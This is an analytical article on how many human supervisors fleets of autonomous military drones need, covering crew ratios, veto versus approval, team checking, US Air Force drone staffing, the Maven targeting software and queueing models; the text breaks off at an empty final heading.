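# Many-to-many supervision of autonomous military fleets: crew size, mutual checking and the isolation of operators

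## What many-to-many supervision is and why it is proposed

In many-to-many supervision, a team of people jointly oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles that outnumbers them. Armed forces are interested in it because they want to field more uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles than they have people to steer. The vehicles mostly move by themselves and increasingly make some of the decisions, while the people set goals, watch and step in. It is still unclear how many people this takes and whether they do it better together than alone. These questions matter most when the vehicles carry weapons.

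In a hypothetical control room, three supervisors oversee 24 uncrewed aircraft patrolling a coast at night. They share one display, which shows every aircraft, its route, its condition and what its cameras have detected. None of them flies an aircraft by hand. At about the same time, one aircraft loses oil pressure, another loses its radio link, and the software on a third labels a small boat as hostile. One supervisor deals with the failing engine and another with the radio link. The third looks at the boat, is unsure about the label, and asks the other two what they see.

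The crew ratio is the number of people on watch per vehicle. In this room it is three to twenty-four, or one person for every eight aircraft. The supervisors are a sector team if each is assigned a fixed share of eight aircraft, and a pooled team if any of them can attend to any aircraft.

### The four arrangements

Supervision arrangements differ in the number of people and vehicles involved. In one-to-one supervision, one person supervises one vehicle; Yanco and Drury (2004), in *Classifying Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a person directing a bomb-disposal robot. In many-to-one supervision, several people supervise a single vehicle, as when a pilot and a sensor operator work one drone. The team of three supervisors with twenty-four aircraft is many-to-many, and it would become one-to-many if one supervisor were left with all the aircraft.

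People can share a fleet without working together, so Yanco and Drury distinguish cases by who does the coordinating as well as by headcount. A human team may agree on one command, which the vehicles then divide among themselves, or agree on which command goes to which vehicle. Or the people may issue commands separately and leave the vehicles to resolve the conflicts. Yanco and Drury left out the case in which neither side coordinates because they thought some coordination was always necessary. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo point out in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* that other researchers had proposed something close to it, a "call center" with minimal coordination among operators. Three people answering separate calls are hardly a team, and most of the benefits advocates claim for teams depend on contact between the members.

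Civil aviation uses a looser label, m:N, for m pilots and N aircraft. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* applies it to "a single or small team of remote pilots", so the label also covers one-to-many operations. The NASA-sponsored group that works on the subject has since renamed itself the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group, according to DRONELIFE's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS Operations* (2026). The group's experience is useful for studying workload and handover, but less useful for decisions to use force, which delivery pilots do not make.

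### Three control loops, and why automation invites smaller crews

Supervisory control means setting goals for automated machines, monitoring them and intervening when needed, instead of steering them. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, break the work on an uncrewed aircraft into three nested loops:

- Flight control, the innermost loop, keeps the aircraft stable in the air.
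- Navigation takes it along its route, on time, clear of threats and no-fly zones.
- Mission and payload management, the outermost loop, covers what the sensors show and what to do about it.

Throughout all three tasks, operators also monitor the health of the engine, the radio link and the other systems, but they tend to neglect this when they are busy.

Failure in an inner loop spreads to the outer ones. An aircraft that stalls cannot hold its route, and one far off its route cannot watch its target. Anyone flying by hand must therefore put flying first, and this takes up most of their attention. Cummings and colleagues blame numerous Predator drone crashes on operators who got these priorities wrong.

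If software runs the two inner loops, the operator only has to answer questions about the mission. Planners hope the operator can use the time between those questions to supervise other vehicles. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles one person can keep working effectively. But people still have to handle the outermost loop, and twenty-four aircraft produce twenty-four sets of images to interpret. Cummings, How and colleagues also note in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that automated planners are better than people at finding paths and allocating resources, but can be brittle when something unforeseen happens. Automating the inner loops therefore makes a lower crew ratio possible, but doesn't show how low it can safely go.

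In 2007 Cummings and colleagues wrote that automation in general could not do the reasoning in the outermost loop, but that claim is now out of date. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) discuss software that classifies contacts as friendly or hostile, and warn that its label may lead people further down the chain to use force. A supervisor of such a system judges a label the software has already assigned, which is a different job from studying an unlabelled image.

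Van Diggelen and colleagues list three reasons for armed forces to want this kind of supervision: radio links may be too poor or too heavily jammed for remote steering, events may move too fast for it, and a large swarm (a group of vehicles that coordinate with one another and take commands as a group) would need too many people. Managers also want fewer operators because that means less training and lower wage costs, as Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) observe in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*.

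The goal was at first one-to-many supervision, in which a single supervisor controls several autonomous vehicles. Draper and van Breda described this future in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a NATO task group's report. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, pursued the same idea. *GURU* (2026) cites DARPA's 2019 account of trials in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, at a time when the military norm was at least one operator per vehicle. Teams were proposed partly because there was a limit to how much one operator could control. Porat and colleagues began by asking how many aircraft one person could control and ended up asking how best to distribute missions among several people and several aircraft.

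### Approving in advance, or holding a veto

A supervisor's workload also depends on how the software gets permission to act. Under management by consent, the software proposes an action and waits until a person approves it. Under management by exception, the software proposes an action and goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a set time.

The workload in the illustrative room shows why a veto is tempting. If each of the twenty-four aircraft needs one decision every four minutes, six requests arrive each minute. A lone supervisor would have ten seconds for each, and three supervisors sharing the queue would have thirty. A veto shortens the queue because most proposals go ahead without an answer, but a supervisor's failure to respond then counts as permission. The crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system had about fifteen seconds to veto its decisions in the Iraq war, when it shot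 down a British and an American aircraft and killed three people. Cummings and colleagues connect those deaths with automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself, but they also note that the displays were confusing and often wrong and that the operators lacked training.

Approval in advance is not necessarily safe. In one simulator study that Cummings and colleagues review, operators of up to four aircraft did best when they had to approve each action. But in another, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and as a result they killed more non-targets at the higher levels of automation. Logged approvals are therefore weak evidence that operators thought about what they approved.

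### What oversight requires

Oversight is the ability to notice a problem, understand it, intervene in time and answer for the result, so it takes more than a seat in the control room and a veto button. Each of these parts can fail separately. A supervisor absorbed in the failing engine may never notice the boat. Another may notice it but be unable to tell a fishing crew from an attack, or may work it out only after the time for a veto has passed. If all three supervisors assumed that somebody else had checked the label, it is hard to say who should answer for what follows.

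Van Diggelen and colleagues insist that human control is meaningful only when the person has enough time to decide and knows enough about the situation. Where designers fail to provide either, the operator becomes a scapegoat for the designers' faults, a position known as the "moral crumple zone".

The m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025) records aviation definitions of authority, responsibility and accountability by Andy Lacher, a NASA technologist. Authority is the power to give orders or make decisions, responsibility is the duty to carry a task through, and accountability is the obligation to answer for an action. Lacher holds that people can delegate authority and responsibility to automation, but that only a person or a human organisation can be accountable. A lower crew ratio therefore leaves fewer people accountable for more machines.

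### The case for teams and the case against

Advocates of teams make three claims. The first is that teams have spare capacity. Problems come in clusters, so a supervisor with eight aircraft may be swamped while two colleagues have little to do. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024), on remote supervisors of autonomous road vehicles, found that one team covering three counties needed fewer people than a separate team for each county. According to the m:N Working Group, NASA's Langley Research Center plans its handovers on a similar principle, with operators passing an "unhealthy" aircraft between them so that one person can concentrate on it. In an experiment by Whetten and colleagues, novices searched a simulated site for bombs and mines. Those working in pairs answered 42% more side questions than those working alone and reported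 less mental effort. But each pair had the same fourteen robots as a lone operator, so part of the relief came from each person having less work.

For lethal decisions, the most important claim is that colleagues catch one another's errors. They may do this through backup behaviour, taking over or correcting the task of a teammate who is overloaded or mistaken, or through peer checking, in which a second person verifies a judgement before it takes effect. If two people each miss one threat in ten and their misses are independent, both will miss only one threat in a hundred. But two people who read the same wrong label on the same display are likely to make the same mistake. Porat and colleagues found that three experienced operators sharing three simulated drones missed 1% of the vehicles entering and leaving a building, while a lone operator with three drones missed 3%. That team had one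 person per aircraft, however, so the result is weak evidence about a fleet with more aircraft than supervisors.

Advocates also say that a team spares people from deciding alone. In two online experiments reported in El Zein and Bahrami's *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* (2020), 125 and 496 participants chose between lotteries, either alone or by voting in a group. The stakes were far smaller than in a missile strike, but people were more likely to join the group for the next round after a bad result on their own. About half of the participants hardly ever changed their preference, so the effect comes from the others. An earlier paper by El Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig, *Shared responsibility in collective decisions*, argues that sharing a decision reduces regret, punishment and stress, on evidence they call "predominantly circumstantial".

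However, people are scarce. If one supervisor can manage twenty-four aircraft, a crew of three uses two people who could each be supervising another fleet. Talking also takes time. Whetten and colleagues quote a formula from the psychologist Ivan Steiner, in which a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus the losses from faulty process, and communication is among those losses. In the study by Porat and colleagues, the team of three reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the lone operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, compared with three and a half. The lone operator had software aids that the team lacked, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the team. A European regulator gave the m:N Working Group a similar anecdote, in which adding a second operator caused confusion because the roles were poorly defined.

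Mutual checking uses some of the time that extra supervisors add. In the three-supervisor example, each person has thirty seconds per request when they divide the requests among themselves, compared with ten for a lone supervisor. If two of the three must examine every request, each person has only fifteen seconds per request. This removes three quarters of the gain, and any discussion would take more time.

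Sharing a duty can also weaken each person's responsibility for it. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for people making less effort because others share responsibility for a task. Ethicists speak of the "problem of many hands" when so many people contribute to a decision that nobody is clearly responsible for it. In the lottery experiments, people voting in a group gave less weight to the expected payoff and to the regret they might feel, which can be read as the same effect. Sharing responsibility may therefore relieve team members and also make them dangerously careless. Requiring each member to commit to a judgement before hearing the others might preserve some of the relief without the carelessness, though it would take still more time.

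### Four kinds of isolation

Operator isolation means having no colleague available to share information, doubt or responsibility with. There are four kinds, and a crowded control room prevents only one of them.

Physical isolation, where nobody else is in the room, is the easiest kind to see. Researchers who study software for group work have long classified collaborators by whether they share a place and whether they work at the same time, and Yanco and Drury apply this scheme to robots. Both factors matter for a crew, because supervisors on successive shifts may use the same chair for months and never meet.

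Supervisors can be socially isolated even with colleagues a metre away, if those colleagues are strangers, wear headsets all night, or belong to a unit where admitting doubt harms a career. Supervisors are informationally isolated when they can't know enough about each other's work. Yanco and Drury use the term human-human awareness to mean understanding where fellow team members are, who they are and what they are doing. A member of a sector team whose screen shows only eight of the team's aircraft lacks much of that awareness and can't offer a useful second opinion on the other sixteen.

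Moral isolation is having to make a grave decision, and live with it afterwards, without anyone to share it or talk it through with. Its opposite is moral support, the help of colleagues in facing and discussing such a decision. The difference matters to clinicians because some operators suffer moral injury, a lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their convictions. A supervisor at a distant base who can talk to a trusted colleague remotely may be less morally isolated than one of three people in a room who each approve strikes in silence.

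## How armed forces staff uncrewed fleets

The fullest public staffing records cover two armed US Air Force drones, the Reaper and the Predator (retired in 2018). Each aircraft normally has two people at the controls, far more than if three supervisors shared twenty-four aircraft. But the records also show how many other people an uncrewed aircraft needs, and what happens to crews when commanders want more flying than the crews can supply.

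### The people behind one patrol

According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a Reaper crew consists of a pilot, usually an officer, and an enlisted sensor operator who works the cameras and other sensors. Most crews work from bases in the United States and control the aircraft by satellite, while a small team overseas handles take-off and landing.

The Air Force calls continuous coverage of one area a combat air patrol, which takes several crews working in rotation. It uses "crew ratio" to mean the number of crews it needs per patrol, counting relief shifts as well as those on watch. It set that ratio at ten after a 2008 study, according to GAO's *Air Force* (2014).

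A week has 168 hours, so ten pilots sharing a patrol equally would each spend about 17 hours a week at the controls. Seven pilots would spend 24 hours each, and six would spend 28. Briefings, training and paperwork would add to these hours. GAO found that units actually had between 7 and 8.5 pilots per patrol, and officials said the number had at times dropped to six.

Even ten was probably too few, because the Air Force's manpower agency had left out several tasks when it calculated the number, including launching and recovering the aircraft, evaluating flight safety and supporting the squadron commander. Headquarters officials told GAO that the number should probably go up, but said updating it had not been a top priority.

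Pilots are a small part of the workforce. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the total for one Predator or Reaper patrol at about 170 people. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that the figure for the Global Hawk, a larger, unarmed surveillance drone, was about 260, including some 160 imagery analysts. According to Air Combat Command's *Piecing the puzzle together*, more than 30 Air Force specialties contribute to a single patrol.

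The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists a patrol's staff by role. It divides the pilots into a group of ten, which matches the Air Force's standard, and a group of four, presumably the local crews who handle take-off and landing. It divides the sensor operators in the same way. The patrol also has 77 maintainers, 30 people who watch the video, 12 signals-intelligence staff and ten mission coordinators, as well as people in leadership and weapons roles.

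These figures are per patrol, not per aircraft. The Guardian's graphic lists four aircraft for one patrol, because some are on their way to the area or under repair while another is on station. Richard Drake, in *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), a guest commentary published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, writes that older drones can need 150 to 200 people "to man each one", but he gives no source. His range fits the Air Force's numbers for a patrol but would be far too high for each aircraft in the fleet.

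Automating the flying does not reduce the work of the 30 people watching video, and may increase it if it lets the same pilots keep more cameras in the air.

### More patrols, the same shortage

The Air Force flew one continuous patrol in 2001 and 57 in 2012. To keep up, it extended the assignments of pilots it had borrowed from crewed aircraft, then stopped them from leaving those assignments. It also mobilised reservists and moved instructors from the training unit into operational squadrons, which reduced its capacity to train the pilots it needed.

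GAO reports that the Air Force sometimes tried to refuse requests for more patrols because they would push crew numbers too low. The Joint Staff, which settles such disputes between the services and commanders in the field, overruled some refusals. The Air Force warned in its instructions that too few crews would reduce combat capability and harm flight safety, but it had set no minimum.

In 2014 GAO recommended a new standard and a minimum for crew numbers. The Air Force had acted on both by February 2020, when the only one of the report's seven recommendations still outstanding concerned promotions. But it was still short of pilots. It had 908 pilots for 1,168 authorised posts in August 2015 and 1,320 for 1,652 in September 2019, according to GAO figures quoted in Military.com's *The Air Force Risks a Drone Pilot Shortage, GAO Finds* (2020). It had added more posts than pilots, and about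 a fifth of the posts were still empty. Patrols had also kept increasing, reaching 60 by 2015, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020).

Training suffered most visibly. For its 2014 report, GAO held ten focus groups with pilots at three bases, and pilots in all ten described limited opportunities for professional development. These groups don't represent all drone pilots, but unit commanders at the same bases also complained that they lacked time to train. GAO later found that the Air Force was still calculating how many instructors it needed as if the training course lasted 49 days, when it had grown to 83. Officials temporarily shortened the course to cope with the instructor shortfall.

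In 2017 the Air Force approved a policy that would let a unit concentrate on either combat or training for a period, instead of doing both at once. It planned to finish introducing the policy in 2024, which GAO thought depended on recruiting and keeping more people. Having crews stop to review their decisions together would face the same staffing problem, because someone else must watch the aircraft while they talk.

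### One pilot with four Predators

In September 2005, the U.S. Air Force tested Multi-Aircraft Control over southern Nevada. This ground station let one pilot control four Predators. After six months preparing training and safety plans, the testers flew two aircraft for two days and then four for two days, according to the Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*.

The multi-aircraft Predator control system first flew in combat in March 2006, over Iraq. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) describes how one pilot could engage a target with one aircraft while the other three stayed near fixed targets and needed little attention. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator. By July 2006 pilots had progressed to flying three aircraft at a time, and the squadron expected to reach four by the following January. The squadron's director of operations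 valued the system partly because ground stations were scarce.

The best-known military attempt to have one pilot fly several aircraft still involved more people on watch than aircraft. With all four aircraft in the air, the crew would be one pilot and four sensor operators, or five people instead of the usual eight.

The savings look even smaller as a share of the whole workforce. At ten pilots per patrol, four patrols need forty pilots. If one pilot could always handle all four patrols, the Air Force would need only ten pilots and save thirty posts. But four patrols employ about 680 people in total, so the saving is between 4% and 5%. The Air Force would still have welcomed it, because it was short of pilots in particular.

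The arrangement also assumes that only one aircraft at a time needs a pilot's full attention. If two sensor operators find urgent targets at the same time, one has to wait. Dumboski's article and the Air Force's account of the 2005 test are both public-affairs reports. They quote officers impressed by the system but give no error rates or workload measurements, even for the combat flights.

Multi-aircraft flying did not become normal practice in those years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities* reports that a general told an industry symposium the Air Force had a single multi-aircraft console at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. He suggested that sensor operators could look after an aircraft alone while it watched a site, with a pilot taking over for an airstrike. In May 2009 the standard was still one crew and one ground station for each Predator. General Norton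 Schwartz, then head of the Air Force, called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating", according to SatNews' *Multiple "Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants"* (2009).

MMC, a later system for Reapers, handles urgent targets differently. One pilot looks after several aircraft, and if one of them receives a strike mission, the pilot hands that aircraft to a dedicated crew at a separate ground station. This description comes from promotional text on the trade site UAS Vision, which reports a flight demonstration and no combat use. The arrangement is sensible because it gives the decision to use force to people who have no other task. But it requires paying crews to wait, and the crew that takes over has not seen the previous few hours of surveillance. The saving in pilots depends on how many strike missions are likely to arrive at once.

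### What a swarm amounts to in 2026

Cheap drones have changed the number of vehicles much more than the number of people per vehicle. Drake writes that even in Ukraine, most of the cheap, replaceable drones have one operator each, which he considers unusually few. Elsewhere, he writes, several people typically run one uncrewed system.

One operator per drone is also an undercount because, as with the Reaper, people away from the controls do most of the work. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher, points out in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) that drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly and electronic warfare support each Ukrainian operator. He therefore distrusts the common claim that Ukraine's drone forces make up less than 5% of its military.

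Tollast describes today's "swarms" as mostly one operator with multiple platforms. He writes that forces have shown something like a swarm in live-fire trials, but have not used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Groups of drones that respond collectively to new situations remain an ambition. Both commentaries express personal views, not RUSI's, and Drake openly argues for buying one-to-many systems.

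Tollast considers Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine sent 117 partly autonomous drones against Russian bombers in June 2025, the closest attack to a swarm. He calls it "swarm-like" because the drones used autopilots and machine vision. However, President Zelensky said on the evening of the attack that a corresponding number of operators had taken part, which means one operator per drone rather than one operator supervising many.

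Several of the largest drone counts in this field come from demonstrations. Tollast mentions researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School who controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, and 100 small Perdix drones launched from an F-18 the following year. A ground station may seat more than one person, and neither demonstration established how many drones a person could supervise while making decisions about targets. Tollast also notes that a 2007 study put the limit at five vehicles even with perfect autonomy, and says that a hundred is possible today. This is a fair warning about old limits, but he does not say whether he means launching a hundred drones or judging what they have found, which are different tasks.

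In long-range attacks, a small team, or even one person, can direct tens of fixed-wing drones with a mission-planning app, as Tollast explains. The app also shortens the planning. Most of the human judgement comes before launch, when somebody picks the targets. If the drones then fly to fixed coordinates, the operator has little left to supervise. The operator of a mixed group that searches for moving targets has much more to decide during the flight.

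Drake imagines that second kind of mission, in which one drone in a group finds a target, another confirms it, a third strikes and a fourth jams or acts as a decoy, while the operator authorises the attack. The second drone's confirmation would help if the first camera had a poor angle, but it would help less if the operator had misunderstood the situation, because the same person interprets both sets of pictures and has no crewmate to disagree.

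Sea and air forces are moving in a similar direction. Ukrainian forces have launched small drones from uncrewed boats and destroyed costly air defences with them, so one mission can involve quite different vehicles. The US Air Force is buying collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave a planning assumption of two per fighter, which was a budgeting figure and not a finding about workload. Even two may be demanding to supervise from a single-seat fighter, because the supervisor is also flying an aircraft and may be under attack.

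### Twenty people for two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used software called the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the paper, the corps did this with roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell drew on more than 2,000. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, marks possible targets with the help of AI, and passes requests to strike them up the chain of command.

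Probasco makes the comparison in two sentences of a paper about how the Pentagon bought and developed the software, and she cites no source for it. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and attended one development exercise in June 2023. She does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets, the time per target or the accuracy of the choices.

The settings also differed. The 20 people worked in exercises, from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the staff of 2003 were fighting a war. Coalition aircraft attacked 156 "time-sensitive" and 686 "dynamic" targets in that campaign, according to Air Force Magazine (2003). That is 842 targets, or about 28 a day over a month, which seems little work for a cell of 2,000.

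The larger figure may cover much more than a targeting cell. The coalition ran its entire air war from the Combined Air Operations Center, which the U.S. Air Force's *CFACC provides guidance for coalition air campaign* calls the "central nervous system" of its air and space operations. If the 2,000 were that centre's whole staff, many of them would have been doing other jobs, such as scheduling tankers. This explanation is a guess, but until someone identifies the 2,000, the ratio of a hundred to one is not a sound basis for staffing plans.

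The figure of 20 may also leave out engineers from the software companies, at least 21 of which contributed to the software. Probasco watched engineers work beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them the system and collecting complaints, but she does not say whether the 20 include any of these engineers.

A large saving is still plausible, because much of the old work was clerical. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) describes analysts consulting several disconnected systems and even carrying printouts between terminals. It quotes Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that 97% of the time went on gathering the data and 3% on analysing it.

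Cukor was speaking loosely, but his percentages can be roughly checked. If 2,000 people spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did the work of 60 full-time analysts. Removing all of the data gathering would therefore leave work for 60 people, three times as many as the corps used. Either the software also sped up the analysis, or the 20 people did less of it, or Cukor didn't mean his figures to be precise enough for this calculation.

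For oversight, it matters whether the work that disappeared included checking. Some checking clearly survived. Mande and Allen write that people still review the labels that the AI produces, and in Probasco's account a strike still needs approval through the chain of command. Soldiers also noticed when bad weather made an algorithm less accurate, and operators switched algorithms off when they no longer trusted them. But neither paper reports how many people examined a typical target in 2003, or how many do so now. If an analyst gave a target a second look only because they had to copy it from one system to another, that check would disappear with the copying, without anyone deciding to remove it.

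Mande and Allen say Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but give no error rates. They also report that the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, but they don't say how many staff were involved. According to Democracy Now!, the Pentagon was investigating in March 2026 whether the system had played a part in a strike on an Iranian girls' school that killed more than 170 people.

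The Army's leaders hope to go further, according to Probasco, with firing units making a thousand decisions an hour, counting targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. If a cell of 20 people had to make all of these decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time for finding the target, identifying it, checking that it was lawful and approving the strike. If two people made every check separately, each would have 36 seconds per decision.

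### Why commanders want smaller crews

Recruitment is the best documented reason. In 2013 the US Air Force wanted 179 new drone pilots and recruited 110. Officials told GAO that flying drones carried a stigma within the service, and that secrecy made it hard to tell recruits about the work.

The first phase of training cost about $65,000 for a drone pilot, compared with $557,000 for the pilot of a crewed aircraft, so saving on training is a fairly weak reason to reduce Reaper crews. With cheap drones, the difficulty is the number of operators to train. Drake estimates that each operator needs three to four weeks of training, which is manageable until an army wants thousands of them. He also cites advice from two RUSI researchers that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures. Each update can require more training, and an army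 with fewer operators has fewer people to retrain.

Commanders want to protect their operators from attack as well as the mission from jamming. Smaller crews put fewer people and transmitters near the front, where an enemy can detect and attack them. Drake recommends spreading control posts out and moving them often. This would probably save lives, but it would also separate teammates who could otherwise look at a screen together. They would have to check one another's work over the same radio links the enemy is trying to jam.

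The demand for speed is harder to meet safely. People can't examine targets as fast as software can list them, a limit Drake discusses under the heading "Humans as the Bottleneck". Some of the delay is waste, as it was with the printouts between terminals, but some occurs because a person doubts a target. Planners who measure only output per operator will count both kinds of delay as inefficiency.

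A force that needs fewer people per vehicle also has to choose what to do with the people it frees. It can give them rest, training and time to consult, or it can launch more vehicles. The promotional text for MMC offers either more relief for busy crews or more missions. GAO's account suggests that forces usually choose more missions, since the Air Force ran its squadrons below their proper strength to fly more patrols.

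### What the rules require

Probasco names Directive 3000.09 as the foremost of the Pentagon's policies on the responsible use of AI. The 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not set a number of operators or limit how many weapons one operator may supervise.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this may mean supervising the system in real time or only setting its limits beforehand, in which case nobody might be on watch. The 2025 draft by states negotiating over autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva also called for context-appropriate human judgement and control and, like the British policy, set no crew size.

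Militaries have good reason to avoid a universal staffing number, because a person who could responsibly watch fifty drones mapping a minefield might be unable to supervise two that are hunting for people in a town. But they could still set a minimum for each type of mission, measured in people on watch or time available per decision, and say who may override it. Without such a minimum, a commander who wants to refuse another patrol can cite only the word "appropriate".

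## Models of how many supervisors a fleet needs

Any minimum crew size should be based on a calculation, and researchers have tried two kinds. Fan-out formulas estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise. Queueing models, based on the mathematics of waiting lines, estimate how long vehicles wait for help when several people share the work. Both use the time tasks take, so they can show that a crew is too small but not whether it makes good decisions.

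### One person's limit

Suppose an aircraft flies acceptably for ten minutes without attention and then needs one minute of a supervisor's time. The ten minutes are its neglect time (NT) and the one minute is its interaction time (IT). While that aircraft flies unattended, the supervisor has time to help ten others. Fan-out (FO) is those ten plus the first aircraft:

FO = NT/IT + 1 = 10/1 + 1 = 11

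Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same result by calculating the fraction of a person's time each robot takes up. Here it is one minute in eleven, so eleven robots take up all of the person's time. They warn that designers can raise a robot's neglect time, and therefore fan-out, by slowing the robot down, even though it then takes longer to reach its target. They also expect each interaction to take more effort as the fleet grows, because the person has more to remember.

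A supervisor at this limit is always busy. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) derives a similar "plus one" rule for a system in which one person helps a group of robot arms, and its designers wanted that person to be busy all the time. This makes sense when a robot arm can wait without much harm. With armed aircraft, it is safer for supervisors to have spare time than for aircraft to wait for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Applying that threshold to the limit of eleven aircraft gives between seven and eight.

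Cummings and Mitchell also add the time an aircraft spends waiting for attention (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With one minute of waiting, the limit falls from 11 to 10/2 + 1 = 6. An aircraft may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. To measure both delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated strike aircraft, with three people at each of four levels of automation. Counting the time people spent solving problems as waiting, unnoticed problems caused 63% of the total in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Allowing for waiting cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation.

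Three people per level is too few for precise percentages. But Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only if, as far as the software could tell, the person was doing nothing else at the time. These supervisors had time to help and didn't know they should. A colleague looking at the same screen might have solved this, while giving them fewer aircraft might not have.

The formulas did poorly when Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared them with actual performance. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze, and did best with between four and six. Applied to the times measured in the experiment, the simple formula gives 2.2 to 4.3 robots, depending on the team size at which the times were measured. The version that accounts for waiting varies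 less, from 1.6 to 1.8, but gives less than half the number of robots with which people did best.

Waiting time is awkward to include in such a formula because it depends on fleet size. In the maze, the average wait rose from 9 seconds with two robots to 68 seconds with eight, so a planner would need to know the fleet size before using the formula to find it. The formula also treats all waiting as equally harmful, although waiting does much less harm to a robot idling in a corridor than to an aircraft circling over air defences.

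Other models penalize delay. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* describes one that penalizes fuel use, missed targets and late arrivals. The model predicts that one person does best with two to four armed aircraft and significantly worse with more than about five.

### Two supervisors sharing a queue

Banks, airlines and police departments routinely use queueing models to decide how many staff they need (Green, *Queueing Theory and Modeling*). Sycara and Lewis apply these models to robots in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, treating the operator as the clerk and the robots as the customers.

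The model suits tasks that each vehicle creates separately. Sycara and Lewis note that approving targets takes more effort with every robot added, while drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort however many robots search it.

Suppose each of 24 aircraft needs help every 15 minutes on average, so together they make 1.6 calls a minute. If a call takes a minute on average, two supervisors are busy 80% of the time. With a neglect time of 15 minutes, the simple fan-out formula gives a limit of 16 aircraft per supervisor, so two supervisors seem to have spare capacity.

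Aircraft wait a long time for a supervisor because calls arrive irregularly. When two supervisors work as a sector team with 12 aircraft each, a call waits four minutes on average. The average wait falls to about 1.8 minutes if they work as a pooled team and take calls from one shared queue. Their workload is the same, but the wait is shorter because neither supervisor sits idle while the other's aircraft wait.

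A third supervisor cuts the average wait to about 12 seconds. Supervisors then answer nearly three quarters of calls immediately, and the rest wait 43 seconds on average. These longer waits matter if the software acts unless somebody vetoes it. With a veto period of 15 seconds, about as long as the Patriot crews had, three supervisors would fail to reach 19% of calls in time, and two would fail to reach 64%.

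The calculation somewhat overestimates these waits because it assumes that calls keep arriving at the same rate no matter how many aircraft are already waiting. Sycara and Lewis consider it more realistic to model a fixed fleet, in which an aircraft that is waiting can't call again. The table shows the example under both assumptions, and the share of calls that would go unanswered if aircraft could not wait.

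| Supervisors for 24 aircraft | Average wait, steady calls | Average wait, fixed fleet | Calls missed if they cannot wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Grows without limit | 8 minutes | 62% |
| Two, with 12 aircraft each | 4 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 44% |
| Two, sharing all 24 | 1.8 minutes | 43 seconds | 33% |
| Three, sharing all 24 | 12 seconds | 7 seconds | 15% |

The last column uses a formula from *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), which deals with driverless cars joining a highway. A car that needs supervision while merging can't wait for it. If k is the number of supervisors and a is the average number of calls that arrive in the time it takes to handle one, the share of calls that find nobody free is:

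P = (a^k/k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^k/k!)

In the example, a is 1.6, so with two supervisors P is 1.28/3.88, or 33%. Reducing P below 1% requires six supervisors, each busy only about a quarter of the time. So whether this fleet needs two, three or six people depends on how long an aircraft can safely wait and how many missed calls its commanders will tolerate. The paper lets the user choose this tolerance.

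### Why losing one person costs so much

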